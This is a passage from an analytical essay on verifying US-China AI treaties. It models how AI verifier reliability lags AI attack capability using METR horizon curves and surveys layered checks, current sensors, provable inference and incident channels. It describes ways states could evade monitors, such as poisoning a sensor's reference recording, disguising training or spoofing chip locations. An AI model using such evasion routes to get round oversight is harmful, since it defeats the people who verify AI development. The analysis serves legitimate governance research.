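| 50% | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 80% | 16 months | 27 months | 27 months |
| 90% | 21 months | 35 months | 32 months |
| 99% | 35 months | 59 months | 47 months |
| 99.9% | 50 months | 83 months | 61 months |

The choice of standard matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Lowering the standard from 99% to 80% shortens the gap by 19 months with a constant failure rate and by 32 months with the Weibull. Nuclear inspectors plan for detection probabilities between 20% and 90%. Standards in that range would put most treaties in the upper part of the table or above it, but a ban on AI systems that could quickly give their owner a decisive lead might belong near the bottom.

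The 5% end is also an extrapolation. T5 would be 4.3 times T50 with a constant failure rate, 11 times with the Weibull and 19 times with the log-logistic. For a model with a T50 of 40 hours, T5 would be between one month and four and a half months of full-time work, far longer than any task in METR's January suite.

The delay may be shorter if a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Under METR's standard curve, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time if attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. A 5% success rate may therefore mean that the tool nearly always works on one target in twenty and almost never on the rest, which is little use to a spy with a single target. If the spy waited until the tool worked on about half of such targets, 99% reliable verification would follow 26 months later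 instead of 35 with a constant failure rate, and 44 months later instead of 59 with the Weibull model.

None of these figures includes the time that two governments would need to test the verifier before relying on it.

### If progress speeds up

A shorter doubling time reduces the delay in proportion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If horizons doubled every 2.15 months instead of every 4.3, the delays of 35 and 59 months would fall to 18 and 29.

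Progress could also keep accelerating. If the first doubling took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 8.2 doublings in the constant-rate case would take 25 months and the 13.7 in the Weibull case would take 33. The difference between the two cases would be eight months, compared with two years if the doubling time stayed fixed.

The record so far doesn't show whether this will happen. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and a levelling-off to the same data, and all four fitted equally well. In its forecasts, T50 reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 under steady growth, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 under one of the accelerating curves.

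Acceleration may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and training can reward correct ones. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If attack tools improve at the faster rate and verifiers at the earlier, slower rate, the delay should be calculated from the verifiers' doubling time, because the verifiers are catching up.

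### Tasks of different length and kind

Attack and verification were equally long in the worked case, but they need not be. Let *La* and *Lv* be the lengths of the attack and verification tasks, and suppose that AI's horizon is *g* times shorter for verification work than for attack work. Then

delay = *D* × log2(*R* × *g* × *Lv*/*La*)

A negative answer means that verification comes first.

Suppose the attack takes a human expert 40 hours and *g* is 1. With a constant failure rate, AI would reach 99% success on an eight-minute verification task at the same time as it reached 5% on the attack, because 40 hours is about 298 times eight minutes. Comparing a data centre's power readings with its declared workload might take about that long. With the Weibull, the verification task would have to be as short as 11 seconds. On a half-hour verification task, AI would reach 99% later than it reached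 5% on the attack, by 8 months with a constant failure rate and by 32 months with the Weibull.

Verification can often be divided into short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so inspecting a thousand sites does not require a model with a thousand-hour horizon. However, the standard for each inspection must account for the number of inspections. Some questions also cannot be divided. Deciding whether a laboratory's research programme breaks a treaty, for example, may require understanding the whole programme.

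The value of *g* could be large. METR found that horizons on mathematics were similar to those on software, but that horizons on tasks where a model operates a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. A penalty of that size would add 23 to 29 months. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at only about two minutes, which is discouraging for the prospect of robots inspecting data centres. These measurements are from 2025, and newer models may have closed some of the gap. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, so the penalty may be a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

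Even on software, AI does worse in real work than in METR's tests. Faisal cites calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. At 4.3 months per doubling, that difference equals 22 to 23 months of progress, more than the 16-month delay between a 5% attack and an 80% verifier. Attackers face messy real conditions too, so *g* should include only the extra penalty for verification.

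The November tests suggest that it may well fall more heavily there. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year ago every model was clearly below it. A treaty verifier that has to interpret ambiguous research would need this kind of judgement, whereas most steps in breaking into a network produce an immediate and obvious result.

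METR's tasks have no opponent trying to make the model fail, so the average-task horizon would overstate the horizon of a verifier facing deliberate deception. Even without an adversary, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayesian reanalysis estimates a T80 of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their method already comes close to the random-task measure, and a statistician who works with them got T80 figures about twice as high as METR's from a similar model. If T80 were a tenth of what METR reports and the attack horizon did not change, the delay would grow by 14 months. An adversary who deliberately chose hard cases could lengthen it further.

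### Whether the horizons grow in step

The formula also assumes that the horizons at low and high success rates double equally fast. METR's original data seemed to support this, with a doubling time of 212 days for T50 and 213 for T80. Ord shows that every horizon grows by the same factor if and only if developers cut an agent's failure rate by that factor at every point in a task. Hamilton's results are consistent with this, because *λ* improved greatly from model to model while *k* barely changed.

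But the match between T50 and T80 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. Better results on hard tasks can even lower the estimated T80.

T50 and T80 appear to have grown less evenly in the later figures. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the reported T50 grew about twelvefold, doubling roughly every 3.3 months, while T80 grew less than fivefold, doubling roughly every 5.4 months. The difference may be partly an artefact of the curve used to estimate them. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the T50 of recent models by up to 35% and raise their T80 by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full to Opus 4.6 would shrink the gap between its T50 and T80 from tenfold to about threefold, smaller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

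If the highest-reliability horizons grow more slowly, the delay will be longer. In the constant-rate case, the 99% horizon is 298 times too short when the attack becomes usable. If that horizon doubled every 8.6 months instead of every 4.3, verification would become usable after 71 months instead of 35. The gap would also widen over time, so the delay would be longer for long tasks than for short ones.

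### Reliability in two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that reliability can lag. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

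Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers removed deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from small differences in how the computers did the calculations. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another AI model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

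| What they measured | Change across the models |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | Low throughout, with little improvement |
| Coping with tool failures and new formats | Already high for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Very uneven, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Stated confidence that matches the success rate | Noticeably better, especially in Claude models |
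| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse |
| Compliance with rules | Markedly fewer violations in recent models |

Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to go wrong. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

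The mixed result on confidence may be the most troubling one for a treaty. A verifier can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to pick out the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. If it reported 90% confidence in every case and was right 90% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help users decide which cases to send to a human inspector.

These findings don't directly imply that T99 doubles more slowly. The score for repeated results treats consistent failure like consistent success, so it stays at 1 if a model goes from failing a task every time to solving it every time. A task whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% also keeps the same score, 0.36. Two years of low scores therefore show that models kept getting mixed results on many tasks, but they don't show that these were the same tasks throughout, or that the models failed to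 become reliable at easier ones.

The tests were also small. Even if a model had passed all 130 of its repeated runs on τ-bench, and the runs had been independent, this would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used one agent design for each benchmark, and that they chose their measures partly subjectively. The models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

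### The case that reliability follows capability

Some people think reliability will largely stop being a separate problem as AI gets better. The simplest argument is that a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task in a set cannot be inconsistent on those tasks, so enough capability guarantees consistency. METR takes a related view of time horizons, expecting the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to T50 and T80 because those two have followed very similar trends. On this view, high reliability still arrives later, but the delay does not grow.

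The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests suggest that the delay can be even shorter than the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attacks, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, which supports a success rate of at least 78%. At 4.3 months per doubling, going from 30% to 78% on tasks of the same length should take 10 months with a constant failure rate and 16 with the Weibull. It took about seven months, even though the later network was harder. Loss-making contracts also disappeared among the strongest AI negotiators that Liang and Xu tested.

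In both cases the model could check its own results. A verifier that compares declared chip counts with power readings can do so in much the same way, and might become reliable just as quickly. A verifier that has to decide whether a state has hidden something can't check its answer like this, and Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress on open-ended tasks. Even on the hacking range, twelve successes are too few to distinguish a model that works 80% of the time from one that works 99% of the time. Assuming a constant failure rate, those two models are 4.5 doublings, or 19 months, apart.

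## Coordinating with imperfect AI

The gap of three to five years between a 5% reliable attack tool and a 99% reliable verifier applies if a treaty depends on one AI system. Rival states could avoid that dependence by combining several weaker checks, having people review an AI's findings, using AI to develop conventional instruments, or signing only agreements that can survive a mistake. These options could make the delay much shorter, and some of the checks need no AI.

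### Adding up weak checks

Suppose a treaty has three independent checks that each detect 60% of violations. All three miss the same violation 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so together they detect 94%. But if each check also raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases, at least one of the three does so in 14% of them (1 − 0.95³).

The parties can reduce false alarms by acting only when two checks agree, but they will then miss more violations.

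| Number of checks | Alarms needed before acting | Violations detected | Compliant cases accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 22% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 6 | 2 | 96% | 3% |
| 6 | 3 | 82% | 0.2% |

Six checks with a two-alarm rule do much better than a single check at catching violations, and they also accuse fewer innocent parties.

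If AI performs the checks, layering them could make 99% detection possible years sooner. With a constant failure rate and horizons that double every 4.3 months, AI would reach 60% reliability about 11 months after the 5% attack becomes usable, and 99% after 35 months. Five independent 60% checks together detect 99% of violations, so layering would meet that standard two years sooner. With the Weibull curve, it would do so after 18 months instead of 59. However, at least one of the five checks would raise a false alarm in 23% of compliant cases, so the parties would need a mild first response, such as a request for more records.

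### Checks that fail together

Independence between checks is hard to achieve. Suppose 30% of violations happen at undeclared sites, where none of the checks work. A check that detects 60% of all violations must catch 86% of those at declared sites. Three such checks catch nearly every violation at declared sites but none elsewhere, so together they detect 70% of violations instead of the 94% that three independent checks would detect. Adding three more would leave the figure at 70%. A state that knew about the gap would put its whole programme at an undeclared site, and the checks would detect nothing.

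Common-cause failures also undermine the two-alarm rule. If two AI models misread an unusual but lawful project for the same reason, their agreement adds no evidence. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many models have to agree. The parties therefore gain most from checks that use different evidence. Comparing a company's files with its electricity use and what its employees say should help more than having three models read the same files.

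### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for checking large AI projects. Three of them monitor chips and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it observes | How a state might evade it | Readiness | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Tampering with the chip or its design | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain | Little |
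| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Disguising one kind of work as another | Needs new devices and methods | Probably little |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals | Declaring false work that matches the readings | Needs more research and secure equipment | A simple statistical model may be enough |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Telling only a few loyal people | Could start soon | None |
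| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Choosing employees who lie well | Could start soon | None |
| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages and hacked files | Secrecy | Already in use | Optional, to help analysts |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect states could get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. With little preparation, the layers that rely on people could give some assurance, though nobody knows how much.

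Much of the work of verifying an agreement is accounting for how chips are used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours a month remain unexplained. A secret project that needed 5,000 chips for three months, or 10.8 million chip-hours, would take 30 months to complete in the unexplained time. A 5% gap is therefore tolerable at one data centre, but 30 such data centres working together could secretly complete the same project in a month.

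AI matters more for deciding whether the declared work obeys the rules. A meter can help show that a company trained the model it declared, but not whether that model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat that judgement as a separate step, and adding layers of metering does not make it more reliable.

Some of the six layers also share weaknesses. Network taps and analog sensors would both probably need trusted clusters, which are small computing centres that both sides can secure, to analyse what they record. A state that compromised those clusters could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail against a small team that was loyal or frightened. If each of these pairs always failed together, and every layer detected 60% of violations, the six layers would miss 2.6% of violations, as four independent layers would, instead of the 0.4% that six independent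 layers would miss.

The layers that rely on employees may get weaker as AI improves. If AI agents do most of a laboratory's research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

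Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they describe as complementary. Interviews would count as oversight, cryptographic proofs as proof-based, and devices in or around the chips as infrastructure. Mixing approaches should make the checks more independent of each other than adding another of the same kind, since an employee's lie does not affect a cryptographic proof. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing.

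### A test with an electricity sensor

A recent experiment suggests that the sensor layer may be more practical than it looked in 2024. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity, namely idling and inference (running a finished AI model), so the monitor did not need examples of cheating.

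The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between hidden training and declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate accurately. If the same rate held for each of 5,000 chips, inspectors would get nearly 600 false alarms an hour. But a large secret project would run for weeks or months, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips kept raising them. This would work if the false alarms were mostly independent, but not if a routine software update set off thousands at once.

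The monitor's main weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a problem. Someone therefore has to verify that the recording contains only permitted work. A state would also look for a disguise beyond the five Kimpson tested.

### Physical access

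On-site inspectors can solve some of these problems. According to Scher and Thiergart, countries could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. Alternatively, chips could report their own location by replying to servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

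Inspectors with physical access could also limit the connections between chips, which is easier than working out what 10,000 chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data that a big training run needs. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

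An agreement of this kind requires almost no reliability from AI, because people can check the cables. Its weak points are chips that nobody has found and new training methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, partly because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to detect.

Governments might be able to verify a complete halt to training without knowing what the chips are computing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. On this view, a treaty is still possible with unreliable verifiers, but it is more expensive. David, who does not claim to be an expert, also thinks that lowering the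 cost would make a treaty more likely.

A less drastic halt would allow inference but no training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in this approach but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

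Physical access is politically difficult to secure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not exist. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, finds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were also political, although technology limited it too. They also warn against worst-case thinking, because no verifier will be good enough for a government that assumes its rival will certainly cheat and that any missed violation will be fatal.

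### AI that flags cases for people

An AI system can search far more records than human inspectors can read. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which inspectors might direct a company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, to search its data for possible violations. People would then examine what the agents found. Inspectors would also work alongside the company's staff, question them and look at the hardware. Because a company could tamper with its own agents, outside agents would usually be the better choice between rival states.

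Human review greatly relaxes the limit on the AI's false alarms. Suppose governments will tolerate one false accusation per 9,500 compliant sites. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, the AI can raise a false alarm at one compliant site in 95. That is a hundred times the rate governments could tolerate if they acted on the AI's verdicts directly.

But the AI also has to detect a slightly larger share of violations. If the parties want to catch 90% of violations, and the reviewers recognise 95% of the real ones they see, the AI has to flag almost 95% (0.90/0.95). With a constant failure rate, that adds about four months to the delay.

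The larger problem is that nobody reads the files the AI doesn't flag. Inspectors could check a random sample of them. If they found no violations in 3,000 files, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged files contained one. But if the company had a million files, hundreds of incriminating ones could still go unnoticed. Human review therefore suits agreements where the main danger is a false accusation, but helps much less where one missed file could conceal a decisive breach.

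### AI that builds better instruments

AI can also help to develop a verifier without becoming part of it. Engineers might ask an AI for designs or code, test the results and discard the failures. They can then tolerate failures, as attackers can, so even an AI that produces a sound design in only 2% of attempts could be useful.

The quality of the tests then matters more than the quality of the AI. Out of 1,000 designs, 20 would be sound and 980 flawed. If the tests accept every sound design and 1 in 1,000 of the flawed ones, about 5% of the accepted designs will be flawed. If they accept 1 in 50 of the flawed ones, about half of the accepted designs will be flawed.

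Mathematical proof is attractive here because a computer can check a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Parties can check tools such as the new FlashProve this way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that an AI provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

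Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that running the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running it normally, so proving every response would be impractical. But proving one response in 1,000, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them, would add only about 7% to the computing needed.

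Inspectors could catch frequent model substitution with relatively few proofs. If 1% of responses came from a different model, a random sample of 300 responses would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For responses of about 1,000 tokens, one high-end GPU could produce the 300 proofs in roughly 47 minutes, and an ordinary processor could check them in about an hour and a half.

Pogorelec describes two versions of the program that checks the proofs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Both gave the same result on every test proof. However, the developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean description and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. FlashProve also proves only which model produced a response, so it cannot rule out that the provider is training a secret model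 on other chips.

Physical instruments take longer to test, because no proof can show that a sealed box will resist a foreign intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teams (groups that try to break a system). If the red teams also reported their failed attempts, the parties could tell whether an unbroken instrument had been seriously attacked.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor for monitoring AI chips in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. They expected most other approaches to need years of research. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but it would do less to speed up manufacturing, installation, or the inspections two distrustful governments would want to carry out first.

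### Agreements that survive an error

A state can also choose an agreement that does not require a very reliable verifier. Making an agreement smaller lowers the required detection probability only if it reduces the harm from a missed violation by a larger proportion than it reduces the agreement's benefit. If covering half as many chips halves both, the required probability stays the same.

In the earlier example, a state that saw a 10% chance of cheating and stood to lose 100 times what it gained needed a detection probability above 90%. Suppose a narrower agreement provides half the benefit but exposes the state to only a tenth of the loss. The loss is then 20 times the benefit, so the required detection probability falls to 50%.

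Reversible commitments can reduce what a company loses if its rival cheats. A company that pauses a training run can save its progress and resume later, whereas one that destroys its chips has to buy new ones. If monthly checks each have a 20% chance of exposing cheating, it lasts five months on average before the other side finds out and can resume its own work. That may be acceptable if each month of cheating does only modest damage. But if three months would give the rival a decisive lead, the checks have only a 49% chance of catching it in time.

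An agreement can also leave a margin for measurement errors. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They do not think the basic scheme could withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, and most of the slowdown would remain. The same error would be much more serious under a complete ban, because 6% of a large company's computing power could support a substantial secret project.

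### American and Chinese first steps

The United States and China have begun with measures that need hardly any verification. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out contentious chip export controls. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) found that experts saw room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust.

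On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to open an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The next talks were due by November. The leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

A reporting channel can work without a verifier because a missed violation does little harm. If one government hides an incident, the other is roughly as well off as it would have been without the channel, unless it wrongly took silence as reassurance. The benefit is also limited. A prompt warning could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the channel does not restrict what either side may build.

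The two countries' position on nuclear weapons is similarly easy to accept. In November 2024 their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. They set up no inspections or penalties, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting a violation because nuclear command systems are secret. The commitment may hold anyway, since neither government has much to gain from letting AI decide. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on it with official talks about military AI.

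Limits on AI in conventional weapons would be much harder to verify, because armies see advantages in using it and the equipment is mobile. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed regulation of such devices faces severe political challenges.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a more demanding agreement between the two countries, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also holding back, but would not need to trust it. The reporting channel could operate before any AI verifier is ready, but the brakes would need a working verifier or inspectors with access to the data centres.
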